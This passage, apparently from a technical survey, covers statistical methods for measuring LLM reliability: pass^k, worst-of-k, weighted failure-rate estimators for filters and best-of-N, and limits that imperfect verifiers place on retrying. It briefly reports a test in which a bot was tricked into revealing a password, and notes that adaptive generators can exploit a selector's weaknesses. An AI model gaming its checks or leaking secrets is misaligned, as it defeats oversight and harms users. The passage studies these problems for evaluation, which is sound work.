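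Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several programming agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Rounding differences and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. A gain of two or three points between two single runs may therefore be noise.

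Unclear instructions are another cause of inconsistent success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Rewriting the instructions to state what the grading program would check raised the pass^3 of an agent based on GPT-5 from 45% to 58%. Before the rewrite, the grader may have counted some reasonable readings of vague requests as failures. Removing random sampling raised pass^3 for two smaller models but lowered it from 22% to 17% for a third.

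### Worst-of-k scores

pass^k needs a verdict of pass or fail, but some graders give partial credit. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, scores each reply against criteria written by physicians. For such scores, the counterpart of pass^k is worst-of-k, the expected value of the lowest score among k replies to the same prompt. It shows how bad a reply a user might get by chance, which matters in medicine because a good average does not help someone who receives a dangerous answer.

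Suppose four replies to a question score 30, 80, 80 and 90, for an average of 70. Of the six possible pairs of replies, three have a lower score of 30 and three have a lower score of 80. The estimated worst-of-2 is therefore (3 × 30 + 3 × 80) / 6 = 55.

In general, sort the n scores from lowest to highest as s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The i-th score is the lowest in C(n − i, k − 1) of the groups of k, which gives the unbiased estimate

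worst-of-k = Σᵢ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

If every score is 0 or 1, the worst-of-k estimator equals the estimator for pass^k. Worst-of-k is more sensitive than an average to a grader that is sometimes too harsh, because one wrongly low score can set the result for many groups. Checking the lowest-scoring replies by hand shows whether they are really bad.

### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

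pass^k combines how often a model succeeds with how much its results vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the variation separately. For a task with success rate p, their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

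They also compare how agents reach a result. Two measures of trajectory consistency compare runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. Resource consistency falls as the cost, time or number of software calls varies more between runs. These three kinds of consistency have equal weight in a combined score. The full framework also covers robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and safety.

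Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on general research tasks and on a corrected subset of τ-bench, with five runs per task. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Using only five runs overstates outcome consistency, because a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

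Researchers disagree about whether a reliability score should leave out accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it should, because two agents with the same accuracy can need very different precautions. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find those tasks and either fix the failures or pass the tasks to a person, which they cannot do if it fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway by arguing that this holds only near perfect accuracy, which current agents do not reach on realistic tasks.

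Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead define reliability as the probability that every run succeeds, so an agent cannot be reliable without being accurate. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "reliable", since few people would use the word for an agent that always fails. Outcome consistency can give odd rankings if read alone. MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 runs on 504 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, which would give it an outcome consistency above 0.99, while Claude Opus 5's could not exceed 0.94. An agent's score could even rise as the agent got worse, for example if its success rate on a task fell from 50% to zero.

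The two approaches are closer than they seem, because (2p − 1)² can be rewritten in terms of the other metrics:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2)

Anyone who reports pass@1 and pass^2 has therefore already reported outcome consistency. The disagreement matters mainly when a single number has to represent reliability. For an agent that works unattended, pass^k is the safer choice because consistent failure cannot raise it. It does not show whether the remaining tasks fail always or only sometimes, so it is useful to also report the shares of tasks solved in every run, in some runs and in none. These shares depend on the number of runs. With 20 runs, a task with a 99% success rate has an 18% chance of at least one failure.

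Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable, giving the example of a brainstorming tool. Selection also depends on variation, because if every attempt at a task has the same outcome, pass@k equals pass@1 and no selector can help. Users of a system with a selector need the delivered output to be consistent, but the candidates may vary. To measure the consistency of the delivered output, an evaluator can treat drawing candidates and selecting one as a single run, repeat it n times, and apply the same formula for pass^k.

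## The failure rate of what is delivered

The most direct way to measure a system that selects its outputs is to run the generator and selector together on a sample of prompts and grade what they deliver. But every change to the selector then requires new outputs and new labels, so evaluators often grade one fixed set of candidates and use it to calculate how often each selector would have delivered a failure. Simply counting failures among all the accepted candidates can give a rate several times too low.

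### Averaging over prompts

For a filter, two probabilities matter for each prompt. Let a be the probability that the filter accepts a draw, and b the probability that a draw is bad and the filter accepts it anyway. The filter delivers a bad output on the r-th draw if it rejects the first r − 1 draws and then accepts a bad one, which has probability (1 − a)^(r−1) × b. Adding these up for all r gives

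failure rate for one prompt = b + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)²b + … = b / a

Averaging b / a over prompts, weighted by use, gives the delivered failure rate.

Suppose prompts A and B are equally common. The filter accepts 90% of the draws for A and 10% of the draws for B. Draws that are bad but accepted make up 0.01% of all draws for A and 0.1% of all draws for B. The failure rate among accepted draws is therefore 0.01/90, or 0.011%, for A and 0.1/10, or 1%, for B. The delivered failure rate is the average of the two, about 0.51%. An evaluator who takes the same number of draws for each prompt and pools the accepted ones gets (0.01 + 0.1)/(90 + 10), or 0.11%.

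Nine in ten of the pooled outputs come from A, but users receive as many outputs for B as for A. The filter just needs more draws for B, ten on average instead of 1.1. In general,

pooled rate − delivered rate = Cov(a, b/a) / (average of a)

where Cov is the covariance across prompts. Pooling gives too low a rate when the prompts with few accepted draws also have the worst accepted draws. This is likely for a safety filter, because a prompt that invites harmful replies causes more rejections and also gives the filter more chances to miss something. If the pattern is reversed, the pooled rate is too high.

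Using a selector's average error rates can cause the same mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is correct as pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α), where p is the generator's success rate, β the share of correct candidates the selector accepts, and α the share of wrong ones it accepts. This is 1 − b/a in other symbols, so it holds for one task at a time. Iyengar shows the effect of using averages over all tasks instead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The averages predicted that using nine language-model judges instead of one would raise the success rate by 10 points with 64 candidates, but the real gain was 4.8 points. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, and a calculation using each question's own rates predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

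### Weighting accepted examples

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a study of a story generator. The generator added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt of fan fiction, and a classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to describe a new injury. People labelled a test set of 100,033 excerpts, each with one generated sentence.

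A prompt with acceptance probability a contributes an accepted example with probability a, so difficult prompts are too rare among the accepted examples. Giving each accepted example a weight of 1/a cancels this out. To estimate a, the researchers drew 100 more sentences for the same prompt and took the share that the classifier accepted, written â. The extra draws need no human labels. The estimate is then

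delivered failure rate ≈ (sum of 1/â over bad accepted examples) / (sum of 1/â over all accepted examples)

With 10,000 draws for each prompt in the earlier example, the filter accepts 9,000 outputs for A, including one bad one, and 1,000 for B, including ten bad ones. Each accepted output has a weight of 1.11 for A and 10 for B. The bad outputs have a total weight of 101.1 and all the accepted outputs have a total weight of 20,000, so the failure rate is 0.51%.

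Both sums must include only accepted pairs of prompt and output. The formula in the paper's appendix sums over the whole test set and leaves this restriction implicit. Read literally, it would count all 2,447 injurious sentences as failures. But each classifier missed only two or three of them, and the researchers used those misses to estimate failure rates of a few in 100,000.

Estimating the weights adds some bias. If a is really 10%, the correct weight is 10, but 100 extra draws may produce 7 acceptances or 13, for weights of 14.3 and 7.7, which average 11. Over all possible results except zero acceptances, which leave the weight undefined, the average weight is about 11.2. This would raise the estimate in the example from 0.51% to 0.53%. More extra draws reduce the bias. It is worst for prompts with very few acceptances. If a is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 draws passes.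 Ziegler and colleagues, whose weights ranged from 1 to 100, acknowledge that their estimator is slightly biased.

### Limits on retries and empty outputs

The sum that gave b / a assumes no limit on the number of draws. The story filter stopped after 100 draws and delivered nothing if the classifier had rejected them all. This happened with some violent or sad excerpts, including one that ended "He died in my arms".

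With a limit of R draws, the filter delivers an output with probability 1 − (1 − a)^R. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this probability for a system that checks each step of its reasoning, and shows that the failure rate among accepted outputs is the same for any limit. This holds for a single prompt, but the average over prompts changes with the limit, because a low limit mostly removes outputs for difficult prompts. The table shows this for prompts A and B.

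| Limit on draws | Prompts with no output | Bad outputs, as a share of all prompts | Bad outputs, as a share of delivered outputs | Prompts with a bad output or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 0.33% | 0.40% | 17.8% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.51% | 0.51% | 0.51% |

With one draw, the failure rate among delivered outputs equals the pooled rate of 0.11%, so pooling is correct for a filter that never retries. A limit of ten draws appears safer than a limit of 100, but it leaves one prompt in six without an answer.

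An empty output is not a failure if the goal is to avoid injuring a character in a story, but it is a failure if the goal is to fix a bug. Because the columns differ by a factor of hundreds, a published failure rate means little without the number of empty outputs and the rule for counting them.

False rejects also do more harm when the limit is low. Iyengar examined a programming agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model verifying its fixes. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, this filter lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

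The weight in the estimator also has to reflect the limit. It is exactly (1 − (1 − a)^R) / a, which is never more than R and approaches R as a approaches zero. A prompt with no acceptances among its extra draws can therefore be given weight R, which avoids dividing by zero. Dividing the weighted failures by the total weight of the accepted examples gives the failure rate among delivered outputs, while dividing them by the number of test examples, including rejected ones, gives the rate among all prompts.

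All of this requires the draws for a prompt to be independent, which they are not if the generator sees why its last attempt failed, as many programming agents do. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that such a generator can find candidates that exploit the selector's weaknesses, so a selector that is reliable on isolated candidates may let more and more bad ones through. An evaluator has to run the whole loop to measure this effect, because a fixed set of independent draws cannot reproduce it.

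### Best-of-N from a pool of graded candidates

Best-of-N delivers one output for every prompt, so estimating its failure rate requires no acceptance weights. The simplest estimate draws N candidates, grades the winner and repeats with new candidates, which wastes most of them. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a better method, in which the evaluator grades a larger pool of M candidates for each prompt and averages the winner's grade over every group of N, as with pass@k.

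No program has to list the groups. Sort the candidates by the selector's score, with rank 1 the lowest. The candidate of rank r wins a group if the other N − 1 members all rank below it, so it wins C(r − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) groups. If cᵣ is 1 when that candidate is a failure and 0 when it is not, then

estimated failure rate = Σᵣ cᵣ × C(r − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

Take M = 4 and N = 2, which gives six groups.

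| Rank by score | Grade | Groups won | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | bad | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 2 | good | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| 3 | bad | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| 4 (highest) | good | 3 of 6 | 50.0% |

The estimated failure rate is 33.3%, compared with 50% for a random draw. The same four grades give estimates of 25% for best-of-3 and 0% for best-of-4. The best-of-4 estimate depends entirely on the grade of the top-ranked candidate, so M should be well above the largest N of interest.

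Ties need care, especially when the score is the number of tests passed. Candidates with equal scores split their combined chance of being selected equally, so if ranks 3 and 4 were tied, each would have a 41.7% chance and the failure rate would be 41.7%. Shah and Li (2026) warn in *Holdout Best-of-N* that a program that sorts the list and ignores ties favors whichever candidate comes later.

Grading all M candidates is expensive if people do it. The method that Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues propose in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) needs only one graded draw per prompt, plus a pool of M others that the selector scores but nobody grades. If L of those others score lower than the graded draw, its weight is N × C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1), as long as there are no ties. This works like acceptance weighting, but it is unbiased for any pool with at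 least N − 1 candidates. It is noisy when N is large, because most graded draws get almost no weight and a few get a weight close to N. The researchers reduce the noise by combining the weighting with a model that predicts the grades.

When a judge's scores also contain random error, the highest of N scores tends to be a lucky one and overstates the winner's quality. Shah and Li collect several scores per candidate and use different ones for selection and evaluation. With three scores, they select on the average of two, evaluate the winner with the third, repeat this for the other two ways of splitting the scores, and average the results. This gives an unbiased estimate for a system that selects on two scores. For a system that selects on all three, they prove that no formula can give an unbiased estimate without additional data. One new score for the winner is enough.

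Scoring outputs again with the same judge does not remove errors that the judge makes every time. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared an image generator that used best-of-16 selection with a version that had been improved by reinforcement learning and used no selection. One automatic judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong images from best-of-16 but only 18.8% of those from the improved model. The judge rated the two systems about equally accurate, while people rated the best-of-16 system 5.5 points lower. The selector and the judge were models of the same kind and shared some errors.

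### Resampling prompts for error bars

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 delivered outputs for each of 100 prompts and finds 100 failures, all for the same prompt. The failure rate is 1%. As an estimate for other prompts, it has a standard error of about one percentage point, because the sample contains only 100 prompts and one of them produced every failure. Treating the 10,000 outputs as independent would understate the standard error as 0.1 percentage points.

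The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and it gives the right answer if the evaluator resamples prompts. The evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, keeps all the outputs of each, and recalculates the failure rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this procedure with 100 prompts, 100 outputs for each and 2,000 repetitions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version for texts grouped by the person who wrote them. This version also resamples the texts within each group and usually gives wider intervals.

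How much resampling whole groups widens the confidence intervals depends on how similar the outputs in a group are. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of research proposals by language models, resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons.

For best-of-N, the evaluator can instead calculate one estimate per prompt and use the ordinary formula for the standard error of an average. To compare two selectors on the same prompts, the evaluator should apply this formula to the difference between their estimates on each prompt, which removes the variation in prompt difficulty that they share.

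The bootstrap cannot account for failures that never occurred in the sample. Ziegler and colleagues resampled prompts but warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because they had only two or three failures. One more failure on a prompt with a weight near 100 could have raised the estimate substantially.

### Checking each candidate several times

Combining several judgments can make a filter stricter. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have n copies of a language model vote on each candidate. The system delivers the candidate if at least k copies approve it. Otherwise, the generator tries again. They give formulas for the failure rate and cost of any n and k, so a developer can choose the cheapest pair that meets a target failure rate.

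Their simpler estimator needs four numbers: the share of bad candidates (q), the rates at which one checker approves good and bad candidates, and the cost of a check relative to a draw (c). If the checkers vote independently, the binomial distribution gives the chances P_good and P_bad that at least k of n approve a good or a bad candidate. Then

failure rate = q × P_bad / (q × P_bad + (1 − q) × P_good)

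cost per delivered output = (1 + n × c) / (q × P_bad + (1 − q) × P_good)

The first formula is b / a again, and the second divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of acceptance.

They tried this on two prompts with older models. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an equation, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's next reply was wrong in 62 of 100 runs. A checker approved 72.9% of the correct answers and 20.6% of the wrong ones. Each check cost 29% as much as sampling a reply. The table applies the formulas to these numbers, with approval from two-thirds of the checkers required in every case.

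| Approvals needed | Predicted failure rate | Predicted cost (one unchecked draw = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 62% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 18% | 5 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 8 of 12 | 0.15% | 15 |

These predictions assume that all wrong answers are equally easy to spot. If the checkers approve some wrong answers more often than others, more wrong answers get through, and the true failure rate is higher than predicted. The second estimator therefore measures each sampled answer's approval rate with 50 checks and calculates each answer's chance of delivery separately. In the first task, it predicts that a tenfold reduction in failures adds 9.9 to the cost, compared with 3.8 for the simpler estimator.

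Watts and Sokol then ran the system with six checkers until it had delivered 1,000 outputs for each prompt. In the second task, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. In 11 of 50 runs without checkers, the bot had revealed something about the password.

| | Password and equation tasks: measured failure rate | 95% interval | Simpler estimator | Second estimator |
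|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 15.6% | 13.4% to 17.8% | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| Password | 3.2% | 2.3% to 4.5% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The paper gives the approval threshold as four of the six checkers, but its predictions fit a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, the simpler formula gives 3.7% for the equation and 0.4% for the password. The acceptance rate in the equation task was 42%, which is also closer to the 43% expected with a threshold of three than to the 31% expected with four. With a threshold of three, the estimators did reasonably well.

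The test covers two prompts and failure rates of a few percent or more. The paper's extrapolation to one failure in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked draw, has much weaker support. Its proof that failures keep falling exponentially assumes that the answer checkers approve most often is a good one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is huge. Suppose the generator produces a particular wrong answer to the equation once in every 1,000 draws, and the checkers always approve it. A sample of 100 answers would probably not include it, but no number of checkers could bring the failure rate below about 0.26%.

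When an answer must pass every check, assuming that all errors are equally detectable can make the estimated failure rate too low. Han (2026) calculates an example in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, in which half of the candidates are wrong, a check approves 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the surviving answers are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. The rate is higher because each check removes the errors that are easy to detect, leaving mostly hard ones for later checks. Developers can estimate the correlation by running the checker twice on each of a set of wrong answers from their own generator.

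*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using a single call made almost no difference on MATH-500 but helped on GPQA. Checking answers with the same model that generated them, as Watts and Sokol did with GPT-4o-mini, may let more wrong answers through. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

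### What to report beside the failure rate

A filter that rejects everything delivers no bad outputs, so a low failure rate is informative only alongside a measure of what it took to achieve, such as the rejection rate. The rejection rate can be calculated in two ways. Ziegler and colleagues report that their classifiers rejected about 25% of sentences when each prompt had one draw, but 50% to 60% of those drawn while the filter was running. Difficult prompts need more draws, so they count for more in the second rate. For prompts A and B, the two rates are 50% and 82%.

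Quality must be measured separately, because a filter may favour dull or evasive outputs. In the story study, people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and chose the better of each pair, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means filtering did not reduce quality. The researchers chose the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95% interval above 48%, then confirmed the result on 5,000 prompts, where the four classifiers scored between 49.2% and 49.6%. They counted an empty output as a loss, so returning nothing lowered the score. The filter could be this strict with little loss of quality partly because a story can continue in many harmless ways, whereas a question with one correct answer allows fewer alternatives.

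Reported computing time should include every draw and every check. For a filter, the expected number of draws for a prompt is (1 − (1 − a)^R) / a, the same as its weight. A and B average 5.6 draws but differ widely, so the slowest prompts should be reported separately. Best-of-N takes a more predictable amount of computing time. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, choosing among 16 images took 16.4 times as much computing time as making one. Training the improved model took about 2,000 GPU hours, which the computing time it saves would offset after about 267,000 prompts.

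## Accepted but wrong: the limit set by imperfect tests

A system that keeps sampling outputs will usually find one that passes its acceptance test. If the test sometimes passes wrong outputs, more sampling also produces more wrong outputs that pass. For any one prompt, this limits how often the delivered output can be correct, no matter how many outputs the system samples.

To find the limit, let a be the generator's accuracy on the prompt (in the previous section, a was the acceptance rate) and e the selector's false accept rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Assume for now that every correct output passes. A draw is then correct and accepted with probability a, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − a)e, so

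share of accepted outputs that are correct = a / (a + (1 − a)e)

Suppose the selector accepts all correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator's accuracy is 10%, 1,000 draws contain 100 correct outputs and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. Of the 145 accepted outputs, 100, or 69%, are correct. If the accuracy is 1%, 10 correct outputs pass along with about 50 wrong ones, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct drops to 17%.

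| Accuracy of one draw | Draws allowed | Delivers a correct output | Delivers a wrong output | Delivers nothing | Correct share of delivered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 10% | 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% | 69% |
| 10% | 100 | 69.0% | 31.0% | <0.1% | 69% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 7.7% | 38.1% | 54.1% | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 16.8% | 83.0% | 0.2% | 17% |

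For a single prompt, retries replace empty outputs with accepted ones but don't change the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Sampling more after the first acceptance therefore doesn't help if the system picks at random among accepted outputs. In simulations on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation.

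Some selectors also reject correct outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. The more general formula in the previous section allows for this. If only half of the correct outputs pass, the 69% in the example becomes 53%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures the verifier gain, which is the most that retrying can add to a single draw's accuracy. In the table, this gain is 59 points for the first generator and 16 for the second.

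By the formula, for 99% of accepted outputs to be correct, the selector's false accept rate can be at most about 0.1% when the generator's accuracy is 10%, and 0.01% when it is 1%. The limit hardly matters with few draws and a strict selector. Iyengar proves that false accepts lower the chance of delivering a correct output by at most the number of draws times the false accept rate, which is one percentage point for ten draws and a rate of 0.1%.

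### Can a weaker model catch up by retrying?

Stroebl and colleagues tested this limit in 2024, when many researchers hoped that a cheap model with enough retries could match an expensive one. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original human-written tests served as the selector, and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ served as the grader. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and older, weaker ones such as Vicuna 7B. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

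In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also converted the numbers to integers, but it passed the original tests because their inputs contained only integers. Other faulty programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

With unlimited retries, a model's accuracy on a task is the share of its programs passing the tests that are actually correct. Stroebl and colleagues averaged this share over tasks and compared it with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. The relationship was close to linear on both benchmarks. Models that were less accurate on one attempt had a larger share of passing programs that failed the extended tests. For several weaker models, accuracy with unlimited retries was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

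These limits are uncertain for the weakest models because on some tasks none of their programs passed the original tests. Even with 1,000 programs per task, Cohere's Command Light had no passing program for a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks. The main estimates leave out such tasks, but the researchers also calculate bounds by counting them as all correct or all wrong.

### The best number of attempts

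Retrying never hurts if an empty output and a wrong one are equally bad. But a hidden bug can be worse than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues also gave each model one point for a correct program, nothing for an empty output, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests, without counting the computation used. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

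For a single prompt with known accuracy, the best number of attempts is either zero or unlimited, because every draw has the same chances. A limit in between makes sense only because the system does not know how hard the task is. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks more of the accepted programs are wrong.

The study includes a simple model of this, with numbers based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% accuracy, and 42% are hard, with 13% accuracy. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table is calculated from these numbers.

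| Draw | Correct and accepted (share of all tasks) | Wrong but accepted (share of all tasks) | Wrong share of those accepted | Draw is worthwhile if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Much later | close to 0% | close to 0% | 63% | 0.6 |

With a penalty of two points, the system should stop after one draw. With a penalty of ten, it should not draw at all, and with a penalty below 0.6, it should never give up. The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and is not always small. It also depends on the generator. In the experiment, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

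### How far the argument reaches

Retrying cannot raise a weak enough model to a strong model's single-attempt accuracy if two premises hold. The first is that the tests accept some wrong programs, and retrying does not change how often they do. The second is that, for a weak enough model, the share of accepted programs that are correct is below the strong model's single-attempt accuracy. How low the limit is in practice depends on the generator, the tests and the grader.

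The false accept rate depends on the generator as well as the tests, though it stays constant across independent draws from one generator on one prompt. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that the original tests accepted only 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and lack the obvious errors that weak models often make.

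This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more false positives for weaker models, because the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that few are accepted, even when the tests accept a high share of them.

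The difference matters when a developer reuses an error rate. On a task where a model's accuracy is 10%, the limit is 88% with a false accept rate of 1.5%, but only 26% with a rate of 31%. A rate measured on a strong model's mistakes would therefore make a weak model look much worse than it is, while a developer who measured the rate on a weak model and then upgraded would overestimate how reliable the tests are. Iyengar found that adjusting the acceptance threshold removed the effect for reward models, but ordinary pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the stronger generator more often. When Iyengar set the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did.

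The rate of false accepts also varies between tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. These tasks account for most of the effect of false accepts. When a task's tests accept no wrong programs, a model that can solve the task at all will deliver a correct program given enough samples.

### Tests used in practice

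Real requests for code rarely come with human-written tests, so the system may have to generate its own. Stroebl and colleagues say that model-written tests could widen the gap between weak and strong models, but they did not investigate this and call it an open question. They also assume that the selector never rejects a correct program. They acknowledge that a selector might reject every correct solution to a task, in which case retrying could never succeed, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

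Selectors written by language models sometimes reject every output, good or bad. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that models had written to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, 88% to 96% of the false rejects came from programs that rejected every example for their task. About a third of the 222 programs in one batch did this.

Some tests are much better than the original HumanEval ones. According to Iyengar, the public tests in CodeContests rarely accept wrong programs, and most failures there occur because no generator solves the task. The study's estimates of the limit therefore apply only to its own benchmarks, although the formula applies to any selector with false accepts.

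### Errors in the extended tests

The study's conclusions also depend on the grader. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. They removed another 29 MBPP+ tasks and 14 HumanEval+ tasks because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Including these 43 tasks did not change the results much.

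The extended tests probably still give the wrong result for some programs. In one HumanEval task, a program fails them if it reports an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. Many such task descriptions do not say how to handle unusual inputs. Programs that fail for this reason count as false accepts, which makes the limit look lower than it is. The researchers expect this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but have not checked.

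They also say that if the extended tests miss bugs, the true gaps are even larger. Missed bugs would mean that more of the accepted programs are wrong, but also that GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt is lower, so the comparison between models could shift in either direction.

### Better tests and combined checks

The best reply to the study is that the limit applies only while the selector stays the same, so a developer can use the computation for checking outputs instead of drawing more samples. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, reports that language-model judges choose better among an agent's attempts when they use finer scores, repeat their evaluations and assess each criterion separately.

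In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested how well different checks reject wrong programs, using simple functions and programs designed to exploit weak tests. A selector that accepted a program for either returning the right value or printing the expected text let through 55% of the wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. If 10% of a generator's programs were correct, the correct share of accepted programs would rise from 17% to 30% and then to 100%.

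The last figure is too optimistic, because finding no false accepts among 100 wrong programs does not show that the false-accept rate is zero. Even if the 100 programs were a random sample of the generator's mistakes, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, about a fifth of the accepted programs would be wrong. Ray also warns that stricter checks can reject valid answers in unexpected formats.

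Combining checks is very effective if their errors are independent. Requiring an output to pass two checks, each with a 5% false accept rate, would then reduce the combined rate to 0.25%. The correct share of accepted outputs would rise from 69% to 98% for a generator with 10% accuracy, and from 17% to 80% for one with 1% accuracy. In practice, as the previous section showed, a wrong output that passes one check is more likely to pass the next.

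The limit depends on the false accept rate divided by the share of correct outputs that pass. An extra check helps only if it lowers this ratio, which is why the majority vote of nine judge calls that Iyengar tested helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. On MATH-500, the vote raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the average limit stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones, and the average limit rose from 57% to 64%.

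If a selector gives scores, a developer can also make it stricter by raising its acceptance threshold. False rejects do less harm when the system can try again, so the planning method in Iyengar's experiment with a programming agent used no filter when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more.

### Answers that took more draws to find

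In the simple model, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 16% on the first draw to 58% on the third. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, looked for this pattern in mathematics. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, made up to eight attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an acceptance and a rejection. Problems in the easy group had one of each in the first two attempts. In the other groups, the checker had rejected all of the first two or all of the first four attempts.

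Three people with PhDs in mathematics graded 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group they came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

| Grader | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0% wrong | 35.0% wrong | 49.0% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

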